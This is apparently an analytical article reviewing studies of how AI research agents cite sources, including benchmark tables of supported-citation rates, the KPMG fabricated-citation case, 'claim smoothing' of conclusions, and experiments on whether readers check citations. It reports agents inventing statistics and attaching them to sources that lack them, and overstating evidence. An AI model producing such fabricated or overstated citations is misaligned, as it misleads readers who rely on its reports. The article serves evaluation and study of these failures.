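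GPTZero has a product to sell, and it inferred from the pattern of errors that an AI tool wrote the citations. However, it published a verdict and a likely match for each citation, so others can check its work. The Decoder's *KPMG fabricated AI case studies in a report designed to sell clients* reports that the Financial Times verified the errors and that the organisations named in the disputed case studies rejected the claims about them. According to The Executive Brief's *Only 5 of KPMG’s 45 citations check out, GPTZero says*, KPMG told The Register that it had removed the report, was reviewing the circumstances of its publication, and expects its people to validate AI content and verify sources.

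### What an existence check can do

Software can do much of this checking before publication. *CiteAudit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that extracts the details of each reference from a manuscript, looks them up in its own store of verified records, on the web and in scholarly databases, and then labels the reference real or fake. A reference passes only if its title, authors, identifier, venue and year all match the record found, though the rules allow for variant forms of names and for preprints later published in a journal. The lookup is essential because language models are often wrong about whether a reference exists. In the tests described in *GhostCite*, their average accuracy was 38%, worse than guessing.

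To test such systems, Shi and colleagues assembled 6,475 real citations and 2,967 fake ones. They made most of the fakes by altering real references, for instance by replacing a technical term in the title, adding an author or changing the venue. GPTZero claims its tool catches 99% of flawed citations, but it caught 72% of these fakes. Part of the gap may come from different definitions, since the benchmark counts a reference with only a wrong year as fake, while GPTZero may treat it as human error. The tool also raises false alarms because it flags anything it cannot verify online.

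The databases are becoming less dependable too. Zhao and colleagues found that Google Scholar has a growing number of entries for publications that don't exist, listed only because other papers cite them. A checker that accepts such an entry as proof that a publication exists will pass an invented reference once enough authors have copied it.

Even a perfect existence check would not test the claim, because it only compares the reference with a catalogue. If the report on the invented drug trial had used the same citation to claim that the drug raises relapse by 30%, the check would have returned the same result.

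## Working links to pages that do not support the claim

Most citations in research agents' reports link to real pages about the right subject, but those pages do not always support the claims. Studies since 2025 have found that between about 5% and 90% of citations support their claims, depending on the study and the agent. The agents do differ, but much of the variation comes from how researchers count.

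### Fourteen models, three tests

Onweller and colleagues put 14 language models in turn into one research agent, with a prompt that required citations in a fixed format and a minimum amount of searching. They then tested each citation for a working address, a relevant page and supported facts. The 130 questions came from BrowseComp and from DeepResearch Bench, a collection of research tasks written by experts. The results describe the models in this shared setup, which may differ from the deep research products that their developers sell. Eight of the 14 show the pattern:

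| Model | Link opens | Page is relevant | Facts supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| OSS-120B (open-weight) | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

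All 11 commercial models scored above 94% for links and above 80% for relevance, but only 39% to 77% for supported facts, with an average of 55%. GPT-5.4 had one failed link in 2,159 checks, yet fewer than half of its citations supported the facts. Newer models did not always score higher than their predecessors. Opus 4.6 scored 23 points below Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.4 scored 11 points below GPT-5.2. The three open-weight models produced a cited report for only 17% to 40% of the questions, so their scores are based on few reports.

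A claim can be true even when its citation fails, because the model that checks support also fails a citation when the page omits the claim or leaves it uncertain. Many of GPT-5.4's failures may therefore be true claims that cite the wrong page.

Applying each citation to the uncited sentences before it also lowers the scores. If an agent writes two sentences of its own analysis and then a sourced fact, the source cited for the fact has to support all three sentences.

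The scores for supported facts may also be too low because of long pages. Onweller and colleagues mention cutting pages at 5,000 characters, or roughly 800 words, only for the relevance judge, and describe the fact judge as reading the retrieved source. If their software cut pages for both judges, every claim whose evidence appears further down a long page would have failed. The researchers reviewed 50 to 100 of the fact judge's decisions by hand to calibrate it, but they do not report a rate of agreement.

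The number of questions is also uncertain. Every model's success rate, the share of questions that led to a cited report, is a multiple of one thirtieth. Claude Haiku 4.5's rate, for example, is 83.3%, which no whole number of reports out of 130 would give. Each model may have answered 30 questions, or a multiple of 30. If so, small differences between models mean little. The 46-point gap between GPT-5.4's relevance and its supported facts is much harder to attribute to chance.

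Onweller and colleagues also suggest a tradeoff between the number of citations and accuracy, since OpenAI's models cited the most and Anthropic's were more accurate. This is weak evidence because the companies' models differ in many other ways. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 also did at least as well on supported facts as three of Anthropic's five models.

### The search-depth experiment

To test the effect of quantity more directly, Onweller and colleagues limited two models to different numbers of tool calls, which are the individual searches and page fetches an agent makes. The share of citations with supported facts fell as the limit rose:

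| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

The scores for working links and relevant pages stayed above 92% throughout, but the score for supported facts fell by an average of 42 percentage points, which Onweller and colleagues describe as 42%. GPT-5.4 lost 62 points, or 79% of its initial score, and Opus 4.6 lost 22 points, or 28%.

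The researchers do not say how many citations each row covers, and some rows may cover very few. GPT-5.4's first score matches 11 supported citations out of 14, and Opus 4.6's matches 4 out of 5, although larger samples could produce the same percentages. If the Opus sample was 4 out of 5, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 38% to 96%, which includes every later score for that model. The trend is still unlikely to be pure noise, because the score in each column rises at only one of the six steps, which would be unusual if depth made no difference.

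Onweller and colleagues attribute the fall to information overload, in which a model with more sources to combine mixes up which source said what. That is a hypothesis, and the experiment also changes other things. An agent with two tool calls can write only a short report with a few simple claims. With more material it can write a longer report, perhaps with more analysis and more uncited sentences, which the scoring rule tests against the next citation. GPT-5.4's largest fall came between 2 and 10 calls, when it still had fairly little to read, so a change in the kind of report would explain that drop at least as well as overload would.

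The number of tool calls also doesn't explain the level of the scores. In the main comparison, the commercial models made between 73 and 211 calls, and GPT-5.4 scored 47.7%. In the depth experiment, GPT-5.4 scored between 16.7% and 37.2% with limits of 70 to 150 calls. Something else must have differed between the two runs, possibly the questions. A cleaner test would give the agent the pages it needs, add varying amounts of other material, and fix the length of the report.

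### The same products under other tests

Earlier measurements gave much higher figures. *DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduced the set of tasks that Onweller and colleagues later drew on, with 100 tasks in 22 fields, half in English and half in Chinese. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a fast and inexpensive Google model, extracted each cited statement, merged statements that repeated a fact from the same page, and judged whether the page provided enough evidence. Four research agents from spring 2025 had citation accuracy between 78% and 90%. Even these rates leave many errors in a long report. Google's agent averaged 111 supported citations per report at 81% accuracy, which implies about 25 unsupported ones.

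In *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) kept this scoring method but made the tasks harder. Seven experts rewrote the 100 questions with explicit requirements for length, scope and presentation. Most agents' citation accuracy was lower on the resulting benchmark, FINDER, than on the original questions.

*DeepTRACE*, by Narayanan Venkit, Laban and colleagues, reports a third test, in which nine search engines and research agents answered 303 questions through their public websites. The results are as of August 27, 2025. More than half of the questions were loaded debate questions, such as why alternative energy cannot effectively replace fossil fuels. GPT-5 judged whether each source that a system listed supported each statement in its answer. By those judgments, 40% to 80% of research agents' citations led to a supporting source.

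Three companies' products appear in all three studies:

| Research agent | Du and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues | Narayanan Venkit and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 78.0% | 66.0% | 79.1% |
| Google Gemini | 81.4% | 57.1% | 50.3% |
| Perplexity | 90.2% | 5.3% | 58.0% |

Perplexity's agent came first of the three in one study and last in another. Companies update these products often, so the columns may describe different versions, but some of the numbers also look unreliable. Zhang and colleagues report that Perplexity averaged 29 supported citations per report, with an accuracy of 5.3%. That would take about 550 citations per report, compared with about 35 in the study by Du and colleagues, so one of the two FINDER figures is probably wrong. *DeepTRACE* gives Gemini's score as 50.3% in the table of results and 40.3% in the text.

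### Why the figures differ

The unit of counting has a large effect on the score. Onweller and colleagues grade whole sentences, while Du and colleagues and Narayanan Venkit and colleagues first break the text into separate statements. The invented sentence about the drug trial has four parts, two of which have full support, so it scores 0% when graded as a sentence and 50% when graded as four statements.

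The same effect can turn a good score into a mediocre one. If an agent's source supports each fact with probability p and errors are independent, a sentence with k facts is fully supported with probability p^k. At p = 0.85, that is 72% for a sentence with two facts, 61% for three and 52% for four. Real errors tend to cluster in the same sentences, which makes the effect smaller. Even so, the effect could explain a good part of the difference between the 78% to 90% in Du and colleagues' study and the 39% to 77% in Onweller and colleagues' study.

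Du and colleagues score only statements that carry a citation, so an agent can keep a high score while leaving its riskiest claims uncited. Hirsch and colleagues measured citation precision and citation recall on the same reports, which Nvidia's AI-Q produced for 50 tasks. Precision, the share of citations that supported their sentences, was 87.6%. Recall, the share of claims needing a citation that had a supporting one, was 64.5%.

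Some evaluations try to work out which source an uncited sentence relies on. *DEER*, a benchmark presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, checks such a sentence against a source cited earlier in the text, and counts it as unverifiable if there is none. Onweller and colleagues use a source cited later, so when an uncited sentence falls between citations to two different pages, the two methods check it against different pages.

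Narayanan Venkit and colleagues avoid the problem with a second measure, the share of relevant statements that none of the listed sources supports, whether or not the statement has a citation. OpenAI's agent scored 12.5% on this measure, Google's 53.6% and Perplexity's 97.5%. Perplexity's figure is hard to reconcile with its citation accuracy. Its reports averaged about six citations, so at 58% accuracy three or four of them led to a supporting source. But the judge classed only about seven statements per report as relevant to the question, and if 2.5% of those were supported, that is far less than one per report. Nearly all of the supported statements would have to be irrelevant. OpenAI's results are also odd, because three of its other scores are exactly 87.5%, which is what remains after subtracting its 12.5% of unsupported statements. This may be a coincidence or a copying error.

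The studies also use different judges, and people do not always agree with them. In *DeepTRACE*, the correlation between GPT-5's verdicts and those of human annotators on 100 cases was only 0.62. Results also differ because *DeepTRACE* excludes pages that do not open, which made up about 15% of the addresses.

Finally, harder questions produce worse citations. The FINDER results are the best evidence, because Zhang and colleagues changed the questions but kept the scoring method. Google's agent scored 24 points lower on the harder questions. When a request specifies what every part of the report must contain, the agent has less freedom to write only about what it has found.

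None of these percentages is the true error rate of research agents. The lower, sentence-level figures are more relevant to a reader deciding whether a whole cited sentence is safe to repeat, though Onweller and colleagues' scoring is strict. The higher figures measure only how often a single cited fact appears on its page. Ding and colleagues concluded in August 2026 that no benchmark yet tests the full chain from claim to citation to source passage to the reliability of the source.

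### Newer models and overstated conclusions

Developers have since replaced many of these models, including GPT-5.4 (with GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra) and Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 (with later versions including Opus 5.5). The newest evidence concerns a subtler fault than a missing fact. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) studies conclusions that agents draw from several sources. It calls a conclusion "smoothed" if some of the evidence supports it but the conclusion is stronger or broader than the evidence as a whole allows.

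Their method first extracts a report's main conclusions. For each one, a "support agent" searches all the documents cited in the report for evidence in favour, and a "skeptic agent" searches the same documents for evidence that limits or contradicts it. The software groups the evidence from both agents by topic. A judge then scores the conclusion from 1 (no smoothing) to 5 (a fundamentally misleading claim). The researchers treat scores of 3 or more as materially misleading.

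In one example, a report concludes that image generators built on tokens look more promising than those built on diffusion, the technique behind Stable Diffusion. One of the cited papers describes a token-based generator that beat a diffusion model in human ratings, but a table in the same paper shows that the generator scored worse than that model on an automated test. A checker that stopped at the first supporting passage would accept the conclusion.

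Singha Roy and colleagues tested seven systems on four sets of questions. Depending on the set, the share of conclusions that scored 3 or more was:

| System | Materially smoothed conclusions |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol with search | 25–27% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna with search | 23–32% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with search | 45–54% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 with search | 46–60% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 85–93% |

The other two systems, both open-source research agents, scored between 55% and 73%. The commercial systems rarely scored 5. On the largest set of questions, Opus 5.5's reports averaged about seven main conclusions, of which three or four overstated their evidence.

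These rates show that successor models still often claim more than their sources support. They cannot be used to judge whether citations have improved since Onweller and colleagues' tests, because a conclusion drawn from ten papers is easier to overstate than a single date, and the skeptic agent looks for problems that an ordinary support check would miss.

The study is also relevant to the information-overload hypothesis. Systems that cited more documents tended to smooth more (a correlation of 0.37), with Gemini at the extreme. Within a single system, however, reports that cited more documents showed hardly any more smoothing (0.03), so the difference between systems may come from the systems themselves rather than the number of documents. This evidence is indirect because smoothing differs from missing support, and the number of documents a report cites is only a rough guide to how much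 the agent searched.

Whether a system reads its sources may matter more than how many it cites. GPT-5.6 Luna opened only 19% of the pages it cited, so for the rest it had at most the short extracts in its search results. Singha Roy and colleagues report that working with the full documents can reduce smoothing. Yet Luna was one of the two systems that smoothed least, so opening pages cannot explain the differences between systems. A model's caution may also matter, since a less cautious model can overstate a paper even after reading it in full.

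*Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (2026) is a narrower test that includes GPT-6 Astra. It examines how systems describe the papers they cite when asked whether earlier research has already covered a given question. Six systems received the same papers, and independent checks rejected 26 of their 38 claims that a paper was a near match for the question. The sample is small, so the interval around this 68% runs from 38% to 100%. When the systems checked their own claims, they rejected 21 of the 26 wrong ones and kept 9 of the 12 correct ones. The systems could apparently detect much of the error in this task when asked to check for it.

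### Where in the pipeline the errors enter

A bad citation can come from a misread page, an inaccurate summary or a mistake in the final draft, and the finished report does not show which. Hirsch and colleagues traced errors back through the three highest-ranked open-source systems on the DeepResearch Bench leaderboard in May 2026. They started with sentences in the final report that needed a citation but had none that supported them. For each sentence, they checked whether the component that wrote it had accurately represented its input. If it had, they checked the component that supplied that input, and so on back to the original page.

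| System | Claims with a supporting citation | Errors traced to the orchestrator | Errors that were unsupported statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Q | 58.7% | 84.7% | about 31% |
| MS-Agent | 28.5% | 52.6% | about 11% |
| TrajectoryKit | 7.1% | 100% | 95% |

In the remaining errors, the sentence matched the input to the orchestrator, the component that assembles the report, but either that input had no citation or the sentence lost some or all of the citations it needed. MS-Agent's final reports sometimes cited the system's internal notes, which readers cannot open, instead of the source documents.

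These results suggest that the systems need different remedies. Much of the trouble in MS-Agent's reports comes from bookkeeping errors, which software could prevent by keeping each piece of text attached to its source's identifier. Better bookkeeping would not help TrajectoryKit, whose orchestrator repeatedly made up precise statistics and attached them to sources that did not contain them, because no passage exists for those claims. Hirsch and colleagues suspect that model strength explains the difference, though they did not test this by swapping the models. TrajectoryKit uses a small open-weight model at every stage, while the other two systems give the orchestrator a stronger one.

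The orchestrator's large share of the errors is partly a result of the tracing method, which starts at the end of the pipeline and stops at the first component that made a mistake. If AI-Q's researcher component produces a false figure and the orchestrator then drops its citation, the method attributes the error only to the orchestrator. When Hirsch and colleagues tested each component separately, they found mistakes in 70.8% of the researcher's sampled sentences and 30.9% of the orchestrator's. Many of the researcher's mistakes never reach the final report, but the earlier stages probably contribute to more errors than the orchestrator's 84.7% share suggests.

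In one case, the web search component invented a claim, and the researcher and orchestrator both repeated it unchanged. A check that compared the final draft only with the researcher's notes would have missed the error. To catch such an error, the checker has to compare the claim with the linked page.

Giving AI-Q's orchestrator raw extracts instead of notes raised citation precision from 87.6% to 94.1%, slightly more than the gain of about five points in citation recall. This is consistent with the extracts helping a model cite the right page but doing little to stop it from writing unsourced sentences.

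Zhang and colleagues also found many failures at the writing stage. They used language models and human experts to sort the failures in about 1,000 agent reports into 14 categories. The largest category, with 19% of failures, was content that looked professional but had no factual support, including invented methods and references. Another 16% came from gathering too little information. These percentages are shares of all failures, including poor formatting and misread instructions, so they do not measure how often claims were unsupported.

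A citation check cannot catch errors caused by ignoring a conflicting source. Yu and colleagues describe agents that find conflicting sources and rely on whichever appeared first or most prominently, without comparing them. The resulting claim matches its cited page, and the conflicting page does not appear in the report.

### How often human authors do the same

People also cite sources that do not support their claims. The best evidence comes from medicine, where researchers have checked published papers against their references since the 1980s. They call a mismatch a "quotation error", although the "quotation" is usually a paraphrase with a reference, much like a cited claim in an agent's report.

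*Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) combined 46 studies covering about 32,000 quotations and estimates that 16.9% are wrong in some way (95% confidence interval 14.1% to 20.0%). Major errors, in which the claim seriously misrepresents the source or has no support in it, occur in 8.0% of quotations. For example, one paper stated that immediate memory is intact in Korsakoff's syndrome and cited sources that never mentioned the syndrome. Minor errors occur in 7.8%. A typical one is a reference to "42 patients" where the source described 42 abscesses in 40 patients. The error rate has not improved over the decades the studies cover.

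Jergas and Baethge (2015), in *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles*, estimated a higher total error rate of 25.4% from 28 studies, and this older figure is still in circulation. Some of the older studies divided the number of errors by the number of references instead of the number of quotations, which inflates the rate because papers often cite the same reference several times. When Baethge and Jergas corrected the denominator for the same 28 studies, the estimate fell to 17.0%, so the later fall to 16.9% does not mean that authors became more careful. *Accuracy of cited “facts” in medical research articles* makes a similar correction and arrives at 14.5%.

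The correction is itself uncertain because Baethge and Jergas had to estimate the number of quotations in 22 of the 46 studies from the average in other studies. The error rate was 12.7% in those 22 studies and 21.5% in the other 24, so the true average could be somewhat higher than 16.9%. Results also vary widely between studies, and the researchers expect a new study to find an error rate between 5% and 46%.

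About one cited claim in six is therefore a reasonable baseline error rate for medical papers. Whether research agents do worse depends on the study. Du and colleagues found that 10% to 22% of the agents' citations failed, which is close to the human rate. Onweller and colleagues found that 23% to 61% of the commercial models' citations failed, and only Claude Opus 4.5 came close to the human rate.

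Neither comparison is fair to both sides. In the medical studies, people read the sources, usually two readers per quotation, and many of the studies counted citing a review article for somebody else's finding as an error. In the agent studies, a language model checked web pages, and Onweller and colleagues failed claims that the model rated uncertain. Specialists wrote the medical papers for journals in their own field, while the agents answered questions on many subjects. The sentence-level results make it likely that most of the agents tested cited less accurately than medical authors do, but none of these studies graded human and agent writing by the same rule.

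## Why readers trust citations they do not open

Readers could find many of these errors by opening the cited pages, but they rarely do. Checking takes time, and a citation makes a claim seem less in need of checking. There is good evidence that readers rarely check, but the evidence that citations raise trust is weaker than its reputation suggests. All of this evidence concerns short answers from chatbots and search engines, so it applies only indirectly to the long reports that research agents write.

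### Trust with and without citations

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) asked 303 people recruited online to put ten questions of their own to a website. The site passed each question to GPT-4, cut the answer to three sentences, and showed it with no citation, one citation or five. Software, rather than the model, chose the citations by searching Google for pages relevant to the finished answer. For 87 of the 197 participants who saw citations, the software replaced those pages with ones found for other people's questions. Participants then rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10.

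The average rating was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The gain of about 0.4 points was statistically significant but small, at less than a fifth of a standard deviation. The difference between one citation and five was not significant.

The paper's tables only partly support the claim in its abstract that trust rose even when the citations were random. After adjustment for age, education and other traits, relevant citations added 0.39 points to trust. Random citations scored 0.27 points lower than relevant ones, so they were only 0.13 above no citation. A rough calculation from the sample sizes puts the 95% interval for that last difference at about −0.1 to +0.3, which includes zero.

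Participants saw only a bracketed number until they moved the mouse over it, which they did for just 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations. For the other 90%, random and relevant citations looked the same. If only the people who looked had reacted, their ratings would have had to fall by about 2.7 points to produce the average difference of 0.27, but participants who looked at random citations still gave an average rating of 7.55. The difference may simply have arisen because the two groups contained different people.

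That possibility also weakens the main result. Ding and colleagues treated some 3,000 ratings as independent, although each person gave about ten. If one person's ratings correlate at 0.3, the standard errors should be nearly twice as large, and the effect of relevant citations is barely significant. The experiment is decent evidence that a bracketed number raises trust a little when readers don't open the source, but poor evidence about how much the source's quality matters.

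Participants who checked a citation gave lower ratings. Ding and colleagues had predicted this from the philosopher Annette Baier's idea that to trust somebody is to stop monitoring them. But participants chose when to check. People who already doubted an answer had more reason to look, and a strange answer could prompt both a low rating and a check. Hovering over the citation number also counted as checking, although it showed only a web address, not whether the page supported the answer.

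So the result does not show that checking citations reduces trust. One of the paper's analyses suggests otherwise, since ratings did not fall on the questions that came after readers looked at a random citation. To measure how checking affects trust, researchers would have to randomly assign which readers check.

### How often readers open a source

Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* is the best record of ordinary behaviour. It uses browsing data from 900 US adults in March 2025. They made 68,879 different Google searches, of which 12,593 produced an AI summary. On pages with a summary, users clicked on a source cited in it in 1% of visits and on an ordinary search result in 8%. On pages without a summary, they clicked on an ordinary result in 15% of visits.

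The 1% is approximate. Pew Research Center had only the next address each person visited, which it compared with the first three links in the summary, so it missed clicks on later links. It also collected the summaries by rerunning the searches in April, by which time some summaries may have changed. It could also have overcounted, because it credited the summary with any click on a link that appeared both there and in the ordinary results. Even so, the true figure is unlikely to be as high as 20%. More importantly, many searches are for trivial facts, such as an actor's name, that people don't need to verify.

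People click more in experiments. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people AI answers to factual questions, half of them with links. When links were provided, participants clicked on at least one 25.8% of the time, but 189 of the 308 never clicked. In a smaller study by the same researchers, 16 people thought aloud on a video call and the rate was 63.8%, so people probably check more when somebody is watching.

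Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, recorded how 12 undergraduates used nine AI systems, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity. ChatGPT had the highest hover and click rates, at only about 22% and 12%. Twelve students are too few to rank the systems. But the researchers had asked them to judge whether each answer was accurate, so they had more reason than most readers to look at the sources. They still mostly rated their satisfaction above 4 out of 5.

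Surveys give a different impression. For the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025), YouGov polled about 2,000 people in each of six countries. Among those who had seen an AI-generated search answer in the past week, 33% said they always or often click through to the sources, 37% sometimes, and 28% rarely or never.

| Source | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | Visits to pages with an AI summary that led to a click on a cited source | 1% |
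| Ding and colleagues | Answers with citations where the participant hovered over one | 9.8% |
| Ouyang and Narechania | Hover and click rates on each of nine systems | Below 25% |
| Kim and colleagues | Answers with links where the participant clicked on one | 25.8% |
| Reuters Institute | People who say they always or often click | 33% |

The last row counts people, while the others count occasions. Somebody who clicks on one summary in twenty may remember doing so and answer "sometimes". But this difference cannot explain the whole gap. Suppose everyone saw the same number of summaries, the 33% clicked on only half of theirs, and nobody else clicked. One visit in six would still lead to a click, far above 1%. The Reuters Institute describes its figures as broadly in line with web-tracking data, which is hard to reconcile with Pew's result. Faulty memory and the wish to seem careful are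 more likely explanations, though the countries and the range of search products also differ.

Even within one survey, the choice of denominator can change the click-through rate tenfold. *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low*, The Decoder's article on the Reuters Institute's Digital News Report 2026, reports that 4% always or often click from chatbots to original sources. Press Gazette, a trade publication for journalists, gives 42% from the same report. The 4% is a share of all respondents in 27 markets, most of whom do not get news from chatbots, while the 42% is a share of those who do. The Reuters Institute puts weekly use of chatbots for news at 10%, and 42% of 10% is about 4%. The Decoder places the 4% beside a figure for active users, so a hurried reader would conclude that nearly all active users ignore the links.

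Readers who do click citations may not be checking them, either. In the 2025 survey, 46% of people who trusted AI search answers said they click links regularly, compared with 20% of people who distrusted them. Ding's participants showed the opposite pattern. The Reuters Institute suggests that many people follow links to read more, but says that clicking may also build trust when the page matches the answer. According to The Decoder, 44% of the chatbot users who click do so to verify facts and 51% to get more detail.

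### Answers that sound sourced

Some answers refer to evidence without giving the reader a source to open, in phrases such as "research shows" or "according to official figures". In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) looked for such wording in two large collections of chatbot conversations, one of chats that users had shared publicly and one of ChatGPT chats from users who had agreed to be recorded. They analysed 368,644 exchanges in which a user replied to a claim or recommendation that could be checked. Wording that invoked an outside source appeared in 31.9% of the answers, and web addresses appeared in 1.33%.

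The software detected source-invoking words by matching patterns, and in a small audit only 67% of its detections were right. Correcting for this lowers the 31.9% to about 21% and the ratio to about 16 to 1, although nobody measured how many cases the software missed. The released records also do not preserve every link, so users probably saw more links than the ratio reflects. Perplexity, for example, is a search product that normally shows its sources, yet its answers contain an explicit address in only 0.5% of its records.

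The logs also don't record clicks, but they do include the user's next message. In 28.7% of the exchanges, the user asked for evidence or disputed the answer. Biswas and Lin found such replies more often after answers that invoked a source, and also after answers with web addresses, which is the opposite of what we would expect if mentioning sources simply made readers less critical. This is a reason not to assume that the appearance of sourcing stops everyone from questioning an answer, but it doesn't refute the trust experiment. Contested subjects probably attract both references to evidence and objections, and a user who has asked for links is already doubtful.

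A user who types "are you sure?" is only asking the same system again. The reply may correct an error or repeat it with more confidence.

### The cost of a check

Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, separate three things that researchers often run together: doubting an answer, checking it and relying on it. A reader may doubt a claim and still not check it, because the check isn't worth the trouble. A simple model makes the decision explicit. The reader checks a citation if

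p × L > c,

where p is the chance, as the reader believes it, that the source does not support the claim, L is the average loss from relying on an unsupported claim, and c is the cost of the check. L is an average because many unsupported claims are true and do no harm.

A citation changes two of these quantities. It lowers c, since the reader can follow a link instead of searching, and Blanchard and colleagues credit citations with this benefit. It probably also lowers p, because a claim with a source looks safer. These effects oppose each other, so a citation can make checking easier but less frequent.

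Suppose that relying on an unsupported claim wastes 20 minutes of a reader's time on average, and that the reader puts the chance of this at 25% when a claim has no citation. The expected loss is 5 minutes. Finding a source from scratch would take 10 minutes, so the reader doesn't bother. A citation that takes 2 minutes to check would be worth checking if the reader's suspicion stayed at 25%. But if the citation lowers it to 5%, the expected loss is only 1 minute, and the reader still doesn't check.

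The same calculation applies to a whole report. Checking sixty citations at two minutes each takes two hours, and people use research agents to save that kind of time. A reader who believes that 5% of the citations fail expects three bad ones to waste an hour in total, so two hours of checking doesn't seem worthwhile. That reasoning is sound, but the estimate may be wrong. If the true rate is 30%, the 18 bad citations waste six hours, and checking everything would have saved four hours overall.

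Two minutes is a guess, but a reasonable one. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, participants spent an average of 2.11 minutes on a question when they clicked on a source and 1.08 minutes when they didn't. Each question asked for only one fact, so checking a claim that rests on a table deep in a long report would take longer.

Readers who never open a source cannot correct their estimate of how well a report is sourced, and a quick look can make that estimate worse. When Onweller and colleagues tested GPT-5.4, nearly 94% of its citations led to a relevant page, but fewer than half supported the stated facts. If a reader glanced at five of the cited pages, there would be about a 72% chance that all five were on topic (0.937⁵), and the reader might reasonably decide that the report was well sourced.

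Leaving most citations unopened can still be sensible, because L, the loss from an error, varies so much. With p at 5% and c at 2 minutes, a check is worthwhile only when L exceeds 40 minutes. Most background facts fall below that threshold, but a drug dose or a figure on which a contract depends would exceed it. Respondents to the Reuters Institute survey described a similar strategy, saying that they verify AI answers mainly on subjects such as health and politics. The strategy works if readers can tell which claims matter, but it doesn't help them identify weak citations, which look the same on the page as good ones.

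The model may also explain why general warnings do little. A notice that AI can make mistakes applies equally to every claim. If it raises p from 5% to 8%, the reader described above still doesn't check, because p remains below the 10% threshold. Blanchard and colleagues found that such warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures they reviewed. In one study, a "ChatGPT can make mistakes" notice did not change how much medical students followed ChatGPT's diagnostic advice. Telling people where a system tends to fail looked more promising, presumably because it lets them focus their checks where errors are likely, but the evidence is limited.

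Scholars, too, have long relied on citations without opening the sources. In *Read Before You Cite!* (2003), Simkin and Roychowdhury used repeated misprints to estimate that only about 20% of authors who cite a paper have read it. One famous physics paper had about 4,300 citations, of which 196 contained a misprint, but only 45 of those misprints were different. Authors seldom make the same page-number error independently, so most of the 196 had probably copied the reference from someone else's list. An author may read a paper and still copy its details to save typing, so the true share of readers is probably higher than 20%. But a copied reference looks the same as one written by someone who had the paper open, and readers trust both equally.

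### When readers do check

So far we have assumed in the model that a check always finds the error. In a test closer to real use, Kim and colleagues chose questions that fewer than half of a pilot group had answered correctly, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Each participant answered eight questions with help from a fictional AI called "Theta". The researchers did not disclose that Theta was wrong half the time. Its answers came with or without an explanation, and with or without three links.

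The share of participants who gave the same answer as Theta was:

| What Theta showed | When Theta was wrong | When Theta was right |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 78.2% | 67.2% |
| Answer and links | 68.2% | 73.4% |
| Answer and explanation | 82.8% | 78.2% |
| Answer, explanation and links | 76.9% | 79.9% |

When answers came without an explanation, links reduced agreement with wrong answers by 10 points and raised agreement with right ones by 6. This randomized experiment is the best evidence that citations can help readers tell right answers from wrong ones. It doesn't contradict the trust experiment, because Ding and colleagues asked how much people trusted answers without establishing whether the answers were right, while Kim and colleagues knew which answers were wrong. The links in the reliance experiment were also real and relevant, and generally led to accurate information.

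Still, more than two-thirds of participants accepted the wrong answer even when it came with links. When Theta was wrong and gave no explanation, links also raised participants' average confidence in their final answer from 4.92 to 5.43 on a seven-point scale. Research agents' reports are closest to the last row of the table, since they surround their citations with fluent explanation. In that row, participants accepted wrong answers about as often as when they saw an answer with no support.

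When Theta was wrong, most participants who opened a link still did not reach the right answer. Those who clicked on a source were right in 37.0% of cases, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but did not click and 19.5% for those who had no links. The difference between those who clicked and those who did not may overstate or understate the benefit of clicking, because participants again chose whether to click. Checking may not account for the whole improvement, since even participants who ignored their links did slightly better than those who had none.

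It is not clear why 63% of the checks on wrong answers failed, because Kim and colleagues recorded clicks but not what people read. Participants may have opened the least useful of the three links, missed the relevant sentence or preferred Theta's explanation to the page. Some checks also failed in the think-aloud study, which was very small. Participants checked sources in 30 cases and still submitted ChatGPT's wrong answer in four of them. ChatGPT was right in many of the 30 cases, however. When it was wrong, seven checks led to the correct answer, so the failure rate was about four in eleven.

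In the model, a check that catches only a share d of the errors is worth d × p × L. If d is one half, the reader in the earlier example needs to suspect a 20% chance of error, instead of 10%, before a two-minute check is worthwhile. A tool that takes the reader straight to the supporting passage could make checking more worthwhile by lowering c and raising d.

Real citations are also harder to check than the ones in this experiment, because the linked page may not address the claim. Kim and colleagues warn that irrelevant or broken links might make a wrong answer look more trustworthy, but they did not test this.

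### What developers gain from adding citations

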